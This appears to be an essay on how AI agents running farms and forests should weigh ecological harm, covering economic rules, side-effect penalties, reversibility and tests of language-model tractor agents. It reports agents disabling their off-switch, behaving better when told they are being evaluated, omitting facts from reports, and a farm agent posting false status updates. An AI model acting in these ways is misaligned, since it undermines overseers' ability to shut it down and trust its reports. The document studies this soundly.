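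Under a price, the agent prevents more leaching when that is cheap and less when it is expensive. This saves money, but the amount of leaching varies. Under a limit, leaching stays the same and the cost varies. Let $C''$ be how fast the cost of preventing one more kilogram rises, and $B''$ how fast the benefit changes, which is negative because each further kilogram prevented matters less. If the cost of the next kilogram has variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of the price over the limit is roughly

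$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(C'' + B'')$$

Suppose the next kilogram costs either $3 more or $3 less to prevent than the owner expected, and the cost rises by 50 cents with each further kilogram. Under a price, the agent prevents six kilograms less or more than the owner planned. If the benefit falls by only 10 cents with each kilogram, this variation does little harm and the price is better by $7.20 per hectare. If the benefit falls by $2 with each kilogram, the limit is better by $27 per hectare. The benefit changes this quickly near a threshold, such as the point where a clear lake turns green with algae. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming.

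Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. The number of farms does matter. If a hundred farms drain into one lake, their separate surprises partly cancel, so a price keeps the total steadier than it would on a single farm. A drought that hits all of them at once removes much of that advantage.

Limits also have the advantage that an owner can check whether they were kept without measuring the good they protect. Weitzman notes that it is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check which technology the mine uses. An owner can't charge an agent for each ground beetle it kills without counting beetles, but can check the sprayer's log to see whether the sprayer stayed at least six metres from the hedge.

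A limit can still fail if it applies to the wrong quantity. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe a 2002 result of Weitzman's in which a tax beats a catch quota when managers are unsure how fish stocks replenish themselves. A quota fixes how many fish the boats take but doesn't guarantee that enough are left. For a forest agent, a rule that ten hollow trees per hectare must remain is therefore safer than one that allows five to be felled.

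Weitzman compared only fixed prices and fixed limits because more complicated rules are expensive to draw up and hard for people to understand. That matters less for software, which can follow a penalty that grows steeper, like the one for heavy irrigation in Gui and colleagues' water-stewardship reward. Such a penalty acts as a price well below a threshold and almost as a limit near it. But it never forbids anything, so a large enough gain in maize would still justify crossing the threshold.

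### The safe minimum standard

In the mid-twentieth century, the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for living resources, under which people keep enough of a resource for it to recover unless the cost to society is unacceptably large. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, made the idea widely known by applying it to extinction. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, present it as a challenge to cost-benefit analysis. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports keeping a rare plant only if someone can show that it is worth more than the crop that would replace it, whereas the standard requires keeping the plant unless someone shows that this costs too much.

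Bishop first defended the rule with game theory, as the choice that minimises the worst possible loss. In *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (1991), Ready and Bishop withdrew that defence because an equally plausible game favours extinction. Two invented cases show how this can happen. Suppose keeping a wild plant costs 10 and a crop disease costs 100.

- The disease may or may not arrive, and the plant would certainly cure it. Keeping the plant costs 10 at worst, while destroying it costs 100 at worst, so the rule favours keeping it.
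- The disease has already arrived, and the plant may or may not cure it. Keeping the plant costs 110 at worst, because the cure may fail. Destroying it costs 100, so the rule favours extinction.

The plant could be very valuable in both cases, so caution about the worst outcome doesn't justify the standard by itself. Its supporters have to appeal to something else, such as what one generation owes the next.

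The exemption for unacceptable cost is the more practical difficulty. Critics are right that if an owner would keep the last breeding pond of a rare newt at a cost of $20,000 a year but not at $200,000, the pond has a price somewhere between the two. Bishop accepts that the cut-off depends on how people share costs between generations. But the agent would rely on this hidden price much less than on a damage price, because it doesn't need to know it for any plan that gains less than $20,000, which may be nearly all of them. If the gain reached $20,001, an agent with a damage price of $20,000 would fill in the pond, while an agent following the standard would have to let a person decide.

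The US Endangered Species Act works in a similar way, according to *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998), a study of rare fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers. In the best-known dispute under the Act, the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee in 1978 to protect a small fish, the snail darter. Congress then set up a committee that could grant exemptions. The committee refused to exempt the dam, judging that it wasn't worth finishing even on economic grounds, but Congress exempted it anyway in 1979. An agent that could declare a cost intolerable would have the same power to set the standard aside, so it should treat the standard as a hard limit and leave exemptions to people.

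### What it is worth to wait

Another argument for caution does not depend on special concern for the worst case. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that keeping a natural area has extra value if its owner may learn more about it later. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose an agent can drain a wetland and earn 100 in each of two periods. If it keeps the wetland, it earns nothing in the first period. In the second, the wetland will prove to be worth either 0 or 340, with equal chance.

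| Choice now | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 0 or 340 | 170 |
| Keep for now, learn, then choose | 0 | 340 if valuable, otherwise 100 from draining | 220 |

An agent that compares averages drains the wetland, because 200 is more than 170. But if it waits, it can keep the wetland when that proves valuable and drain it when it doesn't:

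$$\tfrac12 \times 340 + \tfrac12 \times 100 = 220$$

So the agent should wait. Keeping the choice open is worth 50, the difference between 220 and the 170 from committing to keep the wetland for good. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, favors comparing waiting with the best immediate commitment, which here is draining, for a difference of 20. Both figures are correct but measure different things, and the agent should wait whichever one is used.

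If draining earns $D$ per period, an agent that compares only averages would drain whenever $2D$ is more than 170, which means $D$ is more than 85. An agent that also allows for waiting would drain only when $2D$ is more than $170 + D/2$, which means $D$ is more than about 113. If $D$ is between 85 and 113, an agent that ignores what it could learn would drain too early.

The case for waiting depends on the agent learning something. If nobody surveys the wetland, waiting gives up 100 without improving the decision. If a survey correctly classifies the wetland as valuable or worthless 80% of the time, waiting is worth only 186 and the agent should drain at once. The survey must be right about 88% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when an owner can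 develop part of the land instead of all or none.

Economists have rarely measured this value. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. The OECD also points out that delay can cause irreversible damage. A forest agent that waits for more data about a bark-beetle outbreak may lose the stand.

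### Penalties for closing off options

The wetland calculation requires a list of what the land might prove to be worth. AI researchers have looked for a penalty that works without one, by charging the agent whenever it makes future situations harder to reach. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract $\beta d$ from the agent's reward, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and

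$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s_{\text{base}};s) - R(s_{\text{now}};s),\,0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all possible situations, and $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. If getting there takes $N$ steps, $R(x;s)$ is $\gamma^N$, with $\gamma$ at or just below 1. The agent compares its actual situation with a baseline, such as the situation it would be in if it had done nothing.

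Suppose a field can be cropland, two-year-old grass or a hundred-year-old meadow, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per year. Ploughing the old meadow gives a penalty of about 0.21, because the meadow would take a century to return. Ploughing the young grass gives a penalty of about 0.01. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, both penalties would be zero, because even the meadow returns eventually. Whoever chooses $\gamma$ therefore decides how long a recovery must take before the penalty becomes large.

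Krakovna and colleagues tested their relative reachability penalty in gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, penalized every push equally because any push made returning impossible. The agent took the short route and wedged the box in a corner. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

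Two other tests showed that the choice of baseline can produce bad behaviour. When the baseline was the starting situation, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without the agent. A forest agent might likewise collect a reward for saving a stand from beetles and then fell it. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

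Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by what the agent could still achieve. They give it several auxiliary goals and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $Q_i$ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the auxiliary goals are hay and barley. If the agent leaves a damp field alone, it could later achieve 10 on hay or 8 on barley. If it drains the field, it could achieve 6 on hay or 11 on barley. The penalty is $\lambda(4+3)/18$, or about $0.39\lambda$.

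Turner and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability and with no penalty in five gridworlds:

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
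| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison slightly favors their method, because their version of relative reachability used the never-acted baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass every test if it uses their baseline and penalizes all changes instead of only losses. More surprisingly, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, although none described the harm. Damage that makes one goal unreachable tends to make many others unreachable too. However, a version without a model for predicting later consequences also disabled the off-switch, because the effect came after the single step it looked at. A land-management agent could make the same mistake with a new field drain, whose full effect can take decades to appear.

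Later researchers have adjusted both parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects. That would suit land management, where an agent that restores a pond shouldn't be penalized for the improvement. But the version of Turner's agent that was penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch, because staying on increased what it could achieve. A farm agent with this kind of penalty would need some other safeguard against resisting shutdown.

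In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. They also adjust the strength of the penalty after each decision:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss $\ell_t$ runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for full harm, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the owner will accept, and $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, one fully harmful decision raises the penalty by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. They tested this with a language model playing a text adventure in which some choices are unethical. Without the penalty, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average game score fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a target of 5%, the score fell to 39.5.

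This method suits harm that shows up quickly. Overman and Bayati prove that the harm rate eventually approaches the target even if feedback arrives late, but the delay weakens the guarantee. If an agent decides once a week and harm takes ten years to appear, the delay covers 520 decisions. After ten years the guarantee rules out nothing, and after a century it still allows the harm rate to exceed the target by at least ten percentage points. They also warn that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that has destroyed the only old meadow in a district can't make up for it by being careful afterwards.

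### Why these penalties work poorly on land

An agent can preserve only the situations its model can distinguish. If its data don't include beetles, a field full of beetles and a field without any look the same in its model, so killing the beetles doesn't register as making any situation harder to reach. Turner's random goals could help in some cases, because draining a marsh affects many measured things, such as water level and future hay, along with the unmeasured frogs. But the agent would not notice the harm from an insecticide that kills bees without affecting any crop.

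The penalties also protect what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of attainable utility. Polluting a town's well doesn't reduce a farm's future harvests, so an agent whose auxiliary goals all concern the farm would receive no penalty for it.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a field, because a field changes when people leave it alone. Without grazing or mowing, an old meadow can turn to scrub within a couple of decades. An agent that compares ploughing with abandonment over that period will undercount the loss, since the meadow disappears in both cases. But an agent penalised for every change will also be penalised for the mowing that keeps the meadow open. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the baseline problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes,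 so a penalty measured against that outcome ignores coffee spilled on the seats, which the crash would have spilled anyway.

Using the farmer's usual management as the baseline instead wouldn't count the damage that management already does, such as depleting the aquifer in Punjab. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal, by Kosoy, to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a person. If the baseline is a past state of the land, the result depends on the date chosen. If a farmer's grandparents drained a marsh in 1950, blocking the drains is a side effect compared with last year and a repair compared with 1940. Skylarks may also have moved into the dry field since then. Someone has to choose which state of the land to protect, because a formula for reachability can't determine that.

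Small changes also add up. Suppose a farm has ten kilometres of hedge and its agent needs approval to remove more than 200 metres in a year. If the agent removes 100 metres every year, three kilometres will be gone after 30 years, and nobody will have approved it. The owner could replant any one short stretch and birds would return to it from nearby hedges, but once most of the hedges have gone, there may be no birds nearby to return.

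A running total is the natural remedy, but *CASEL* (2026) reports that in one test on software agents, a budget for accumulated expected harm led to more requests for approval without reducing harm. Once the budget was full, the agent asked about even low-risk actions. A hedge total should work better, because the harm depends on how much hedge is left. The agent would compare the current length with a fixed map and ask before going below nine kilometres, however many years the decline had taken.

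### Sorting actions by how long they take to undo

Since no general penalty is ready for land, an owner can instead sort actions in advance, as researchers have begun to do for software agents. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into those that change nothing, those an agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can't undo. They argue that the last two kinds limit how well any agent can respond when its user changes their mind, however well it plans. Planting saplings after felling an old wood only compensates for the loss, just as sending a correction only compensates for a mistaken email.

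Almost everything on land grows back to some extent, so recovery time is a more useful measure than whether a change can be undone. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines reversibility by time and cost thresholds that people agree in advance. The cut-offs below are judgements, and the recovery times are rough because they vary with soil and climate.

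| Time to reverse | On a farm | In a forest | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a year | Change irrigation times or seed density | Postpone a thinning | Act |
| One to ten years | Plough a recently sown flower margin | Clear young scrub from a glade | Act and report |
| More than ten years | Remove an old hedge or plough an old meadow | Fell a mature stand | Wait for approval |
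| No reliable way back | Drain a bog or destroy the last local population of a species | Clear an ancient wood | Wait for approval, with a hard limit until a person lifts it |

An agent judging whether a change can be undone has to count the time recovery would take, which can be very different from the time the action takes. A crew can fell a mature stand in a week, but the trees need a century to grow back. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that planning software fails to distinguish these times if it treats the distance between two situations as the same in both directions. It can then risk an irreversible outcome to save a little time. Restoration can also be incomplete. David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues (2012) combined data from 621 restored and newly created wetlands and found that even after a century, their plant and animal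 life remained about a quarter poorer than that of comparable natural wetlands.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action fully reversible. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state, so the agent should have a plant survey before it ploughs a meadow. Second, the person responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's permission. A farmer may need a neighbour's permission to rewet a field if doing so would flood the neighbour's land. Third, the change must not have already reached anyone outside or led them to act on it. Applying fertiliser fails this condition whenever nitrate reaches the town's water, even though the farmer can choose a lower dose next year.

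If applied strictly, the conditions would require approval for every load of fertiliser. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs of a software agent and found that their system would have requested approval 1,904 times. A farmer who received that many requests would probably start approving them without reading them. It would be better for the farmer to approve a total for the season, with limits on dose and distance from water, and let the agent work within those bounds.

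The sorting also needs human judgement. Waghmare and Sufi had a reviewer, with AI help, rate 148 software actions they had already classified. Only 75 ratings matched, and 67 of the others were stricter. People will probably disagree at least as much about meadows. Waghmare and Sufi's system puts any action it doesn't recognise in the strictest class, and a farm agent should do the same. They also warn that reversibility doesn't measure severity. Felling one 60-year-old spruce takes 60 years to reverse but may hardly matter, while spraying a flowering crop could kill a season's bees. An owner should therefore move actions up or down the table according to how much damage each could do.

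The owner needs to hear about an action in the middle class while there is still time to do something about it. A farmer who learns within a few days that the agent has ploughed a flower margin can resow it that autumn. But an agent may not report reliably. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language-model agents requests that could apply to either of two records. When the action was made undoable, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the newest models, which were much more careful in the other experiments. Even so, it is safer to have the tractor's own log send the report automatically.

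Waiting for approval is risky when damage spreads quickly. In a hot summer, bark beetles can produce a new generation in about two months, so a week's delay in felling infested spruces can let the beetles kill many more trees. An owner can approve in advance the felling of a fixed number of visibly infested trees, and name someone to answer requests to fell more.

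## Written instructions and trained values in language-model farm agents

An owner can't write a rule for every action in advance. Suppose a language model is steering a tractor through maize and a hare stays still in the row ahead. If no rule mentions hares, what the model does depends on how the developer trained it and how its instructions describe the job. The owner can usually change some of the instructions but has almost no control over the training.

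### Where the priorities come from

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic first trains a model to predict a vast amount of text, including pest-control manuals and campaigns against animal cruelty. It then trains the model on examples and scored answers to make some kinds of response more likely. Both companies publish principles that describe the behaviour they want and guide this training, but the training doesn't always achieve what the developer intended.

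An operator (a business that builds a product on the model) then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any particular job. For a farm agent, the operator might be a tractor maker, and the farmer would be a user of its product. The model receives the task last, such as sowing a field by Friday, along with maps and sensor readings.

Written instructions and trained values don't normally include a figure for how much maize to give up to keep a hare. The model in effect decides this anew each time, and a few words can change its answer, just as a line in the prompt changed what the maize agents pursued in Gui and colleagues' simulations.

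Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares its model Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. It says Claude should weigh harm to third parties by how likely, severe and reversible it is. Its long list of values to consider includes the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally, and it also calls for care with things Claude can't replace, including in the natural world. It holds Claude to a stricter standard for harm it would cause itself than for harm that nobody asked it to prevent, so Claude has much stronger grounds to steer farm machinery around a hare than to redesign the farm for hares.

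OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises often, puts more weight on who gave an instruction. The editions of late 2025 set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules outrank the operator's, and the operator's outrank the user's. They tell the model not to pursue goals beyond those implied by its instructions and the Spec, and not to act as an enforcer of morality. But they also tell a model that acts in the world to stay within an agreed scope, limit side effects and check before doing something hard to reverse. Their rules on harm are mainly about people.

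Neither document specifies how much yield a farm agent should give up for wildlife, and a developer could hardly write one rule that would suit every farm. Tests are a better guide than the documents to what the models do.

### Two tractors and eighteen animals

Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, put language models in charge of a harvest in a simple grid game. The same model controls two tractors, and a shift runs as follows:

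1. At the barn, the model picks a crop to fetch. Six crops belong to the farm and five belong to a neighbour.
2. An autopilot drives the tractor there and back. The pasture on the way holds nine farm animals, nine wild animals, hay bales and rocks.
3. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier choices, decides what to do. It can drive on, swerve or leave the pasture altogether. Swerving usually costs 2 units of fuel, from a tank of about 200. Driving over an animal or a bale costs nothing, while hitting a rock costs 10 units and dents the tractor.
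4. The program counts the crops, the fuel and the animals killed, so no model has to grade another.

Each model played 30 shifts under each of two briefings. The morality briefing says that the team's score depends on crops, teamwork and whether the driver behaves as a moral agent, with "moral" deliberately left undefined. The neutral briefing leaves out morality, and neither briefing mentions animals.

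In the main runs, under the morality briefing, nine models made 7,201 decisions about obstacles, 3,951 of them about animals.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality briefing | Animals driven over, neutral briefing | Own crops per shift (of 6) | Neighbour's crops per shift (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
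| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The crop figures come from the morality briefing. Every model avoided about 99% or more of the rocks, so they could all use the controls and account for the prices, and any model that drove over an animal chose to do so.

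The neutral briefing removed nearly all restraint. Among reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the six with comparable results each drove over more than 84% of the animals. Sonnet 5, which drove over 99%, isn't among the six because its reasoning was effectively off in that run. In its working under the morality briefing, Haiku called a pig "a living creature" and paid to go round it. Under the neutral briefing, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

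However, the neutral briefing is less neutral than its name suggests, because both briefings tell the model that it can flatten anything except a rock, "exactly as if the tile were empty ground". A new farmhand who heard that from the boss might also conclude that the boss didn't care about the animals. So the result is better evidence of how easily such wording leads a model to disregard animals than of what a model would do without guidance. It's also an imperfect test of the published principles, since Haiku 4.5 came out before Anthropic's 2026 constitution.

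Reasoning mattered too, though less than the moral line. When Brazilek and colleagues turned reasoning off under the morality briefing, Haiku's rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. Reasoning takes time and money, so a tractor maker that wants instant answers from a cheap model would be tempted to leave it out. More reasoning didn't always help. In a side experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 drove over 0.6% of animals whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high.

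### Mercy and the harvest

GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn from its own farm and killed three animals in 712 encounters, which undercuts the idea that an agent has to be ruthless to be productive. If the neighbour's corn counts as well, GPT-4o mini, which killed nearly every animal it encountered, had the highest total, with 9.6 crops per shift to Terra's 8.7. The difference is mostly corn that GPT-4o mini stole from the neighbour.

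The game also could not show a real conflict between harvesting and avoiding harm, because each tractor has enough fuel to harvest the whole field without hitting anything, and no model ever ran out. On a farm, a detour around a nest takes minutes that may be needed to finish the harvest before it rains.

All nine models took the neighbour's corn, and the morality briefing made no significant difference to how much they took. The briefing did make a difference for animals, where the tractor stopped and the model had to choose whether to continue. The neighbour's crops appeared only in a list of destinations, with the fuel needed to reach each one. Much ecological harm on a farm is more like the corn case. A nitrogen plan lists doses and their costs, and the model gets no separate prompt to decide whether to risk harming a stream.

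### Wild animals, prices and four bullets

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, the chance that all nine would lean the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^9 \approx 0.4\%$$

so luck is an unlikely explanation, although models trained on similar text don't give nine fully independent results. Boars fared worse than pigs in every model. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were protecting the farmer's assets. They also note that a driver might regard mice and opossums as pests, and none of the models gave a reason for the difference in its messages to the crew. Either explanation is bad news for a skylark, which nobody owns.

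To see how far mercy depended on cost, Brazilek and colleagues varied the price of swerving from 1 to 8 units of fuel. Sonnet 5 responded most clearly. Its rate was 19.0% at a price of 2 and 38.7% at a price of 8, which gives an elasticity, the percentage rise in killing for each 1% rise in price, of about

$$\frac{\ln(38.7/19.0)}{\ln(8/2)} \approx 0.5$$

Four of the six models in this test killed significantly more animals as swerving required more fuel, but Terra still spared about 95% when swerving required the most. Fuel use doesn't fully explain the killings, because some models drove over animals even when swerving required no extra fuel, which was true of about a fifth of swerves.

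Brazilek and colleagues found that leftover text in the briefings made two models kill more often, an awkward result for anyone who writes instructions. The text was a section called "Controls", from an earlier version of the game, with four bullets about moving, fuel, crops and sending messages. Removing it cut Sonnet 5's kill rate under the morality briefing from 18% to 3%, and Gemini's from 39% to 4%. A block of the same length about the weather and the radio channel had no such effect, so the length of the text wasn't the cause. Putting back any one bullet raised Gemini's rate by only a few points. The bullets seem to work together, perhaps because they make the model behave like a machine operator following a manual. With the section in place, Gemini cited the rule about flattening in 61% of its kills.

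Brazilek and colleagues conclude that values in a system prompt are fragile. That seems right for the middling models, and it matters because a real farm prompt would contain pages of operating instructions. But Terra, Sol and DeepSeek stayed below 3% with the bullets in place, so the result is also a reason to choose the model carefully.

Brazilek and colleagues gave two models more information about the evaluation to find out whether the merciful models could have detected that it was a test of kindness to animals.

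| Model | Standard morality briefing | Told that the shift is an evaluation | Told that treatment of animals affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

Sonnet 5 behaved better when told it was being evaluated, which is a reason to distrust good behaviour in an announced trial. Haiku's change was small enough to be due to chance. Naming animals in the score had a much larger effect on both models, so neither had already been acting as if animals counted toward it.

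The models worked on a grid of 24 by 16 squares and could not ask the farmer questions. In their reasoning, many described the shift as a game or a simulation, and a model that runs over a simulated pig may not run over a real one. Detecting animals was also easier than it would be on a farm, because the prompt named every animal and gave its position, whereas a camera may miss a leveret in long grass.

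The program treated an unreadable reply as a decision to drive on. This hardly affected the nine models, whose replies were unreadable only 0.2% of the time. But Brazilek and colleagues excluded a tenth model, Claude Opus 5, because a content filter left 26.5% of its animal encounters without an answer. A real tractor following the same rule would have driven on and killed an animal in each of those encounters.

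### A corn farm with a constitution

The best-known attempt to put a language model in charge of a real crop is Proof of Corn, which began in January 2026. *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026) traces it to an argument in which the investor Fred Wilson said that AI could write code but couldn't affect the physical world. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein responded by setting up "Farmer Fred", an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code. Its job was to find land and people by email and sell sweet corn at a New York farmers' market by 2 August.

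Goldstein's agent operates under a written constitution, separate from Anthropic's, which favours "regenerative agriculture", "sustainable practices" and "global citizenship". These aims are attractive, but they don't settle how much yield to give up for them. *Across 20 corn farms in South Dakota, Nebraska, North Dakota and Minnesota* (Brown, 2026) discusses a 2018 study in which regenerative fields yielded 29% less grain than conventional ones but earned more. The study put the gain in profit at 78%, 70% and nearly double in different places. A manager told to farm regeneratively could therefore accept nearly a third less corn, or could seek the profit while keeping the yield, and claim to be following the constitution either way.

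When Fred recorded reasons for its decisions in the first half of June, it cited fiduciary duty and collaboration with people, not regenerative farming. That may be because nearly all of those decisions were about email. In one post, Fred described the plot as 10,000 square feet of pasture about to become a corn field. Ploughing up grass would be an odd first step for a regenerative farm, since it releases carbon from the soil, but Fred's posts aren't reliable. On 12 June it posted that the seeds were still in a truck, although its own daily check that day showed that Dan Nelson, the Iowa farmer working with the project, had finished planting on 22 May.

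The website called Fred fully autonomous. When Xu asked, Fred replied that Goldstein, Nelson and Nelson's uncle Joseph were the real authorities. She also asked Fred to remove her email address from the website. It promised three times to do so, but traces of her details remained. From 4 to 15 June, Fred's daily checks repeatedly gave top priority to answering Nelson's question about monitoring equipment, but none recorded any action as carried out. Several flagged the matter for human approval.

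The outcome of the season is unconfirmed. Xu's profile came out in November, but she wrote it in spring, so it doesn't show whether any corn reached the market. The corn was probably planted too late to meet the 2 August target, because an 80-day variety sown on 22 May ripens around 10 August. Even a good harvest would be little evidence about a manager's ecological judgement unless somebody had also surveyed the plot.

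A smaller project gives the model more direct control. In Semafor's *claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*, the developer Martin DeVido describes a system in Boise, Idaho, in which he plants the seedlings and Claude decides how much to water them, using soil moisture, leaf temperature and a camera. This works without a constitution because the model makes one kind of decision and soon gets feedback from the leaves. Fred had a broad mandate and high ideals but could not do physical work itself, and it struggled to get a reply sent. The Nebraska maize trial fell between the two, since a model made most of the growing decisions but researchers could change them.

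### When the instructions are silent

No owner will write a prompt that covers every species and habitat on the farm, so somebody has to decide how the agent handles what the prompt leaves out. There are three plausible defaults.

The agent could serve the owner within the law. The farmer bears the losses and answers for the land, and a legislature is a better place than a software company to decide what farmers owe to wildlife. If thousands of farms used one model, the ethical preferences its maker trained into it would in effect become farm policy without a vote. Many people also disagree with campaigners about the ethics of treating animals, and it isn't obvious that a farm agent should overrule them. Loyalty also protects the farmer from the software's maker, which might prefer an agent that recommends the maker's own fertiliser. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Ella Genasci Smith,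 Victor Wu and Jennifer King argued in a Stanford paper in August 2026 that agents should act solely in the user's interest, because users can't detect such conflicts of interest. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June, would impose similar duties that users can't waive.

Alternatively, the agent could show restraint without being told to. Farm work has always relied on people who did slightly more than the law required. A driver who lifts the mower over a nest doesn't call the owner first, and few owners would object. If software replaces the driver and does only what it is told, that care is lost without anyone having decided to give it up. Unprompted restraint also covers harm that the law doesn't yet address. Its weakness is that the owner pays for values someone else chose, perhaps without knowing it. It can also be inconsistent. Sol treated hay bales almost as carefully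 as animals, while all three animals Terra harmed were boars.

The third default is to pause and ask, which leaves the decision with the farmer but makes sure the farmer actually makes one. It suits cases where either the agent or the farmer knows something the other doesn't, and where one answer can settle many similar cases. But the earlier count of approval requests from a software agent suggests that people who are asked too often start approving by reflex. Asking also works only if somebody answers, as Nelson's experience shows.

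### The skylark patch

Suppose a 20-hectare field of English winter wheat has a stony patch of 0.3 hectares where the crop comes up thin. The yield map shows 4 tonnes per hectare there and 9 elsewhere, and the software labels the patch as waste. More seed and fertiliser would raise it to 7 tonnes. At €200 a tonne, the extra grain would be worth €180 a year and the inputs would cost €60, a gain of €120, or about a third of one per cent of the field's grain revenue. A pair of skylarks nests in the patch. The farmer has told the agent to raise the field's profit and hasn't mentioned birds.

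| Default | May: the camera finds a nest in the tractor's path | October: the farm's records show that skylarks nest in the patch | October: nobody has recorded any birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the owner within the law | Goes round | Improves the patch | Improves the patch |
| Show restraint unasked | Goes round | Leaves the patch alone | Improves the patch |
| Pause and ask | Stops, then goes round | Asks before sowing | Improves the patch |

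In May the three defaults give the same result. English law makes it an offence to destroy a wild bird's nest intentionally while the bird is using it. There is a defence for the unavoidable results of lawful work, but an owner could hardly rely on it if the tractor's camera showed the nest and there was room to steer around it. The law protects the nest for only a few weeks, and it doesn't protect the thin wheat that attracted the birds.

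The defaults agree again in the last column, and the skylarks lose out because the agent has no record of them. A bird survey would help the skylarks more than any change to the prompt, unless the agent treats every unsurveyed thin patch as possible habitat.

So the choice of default decides only the middle case, and there asking seems best. The wheat doesn't go in for weeks, so a question delays nothing. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the farmer would value keeping the skylarks at €300 a year, and otherwise the farmer doesn't mind. If the agent improves the patch without asking, the expected gain in the first year is

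$$120 - 0.1 \times 300 = 90$$

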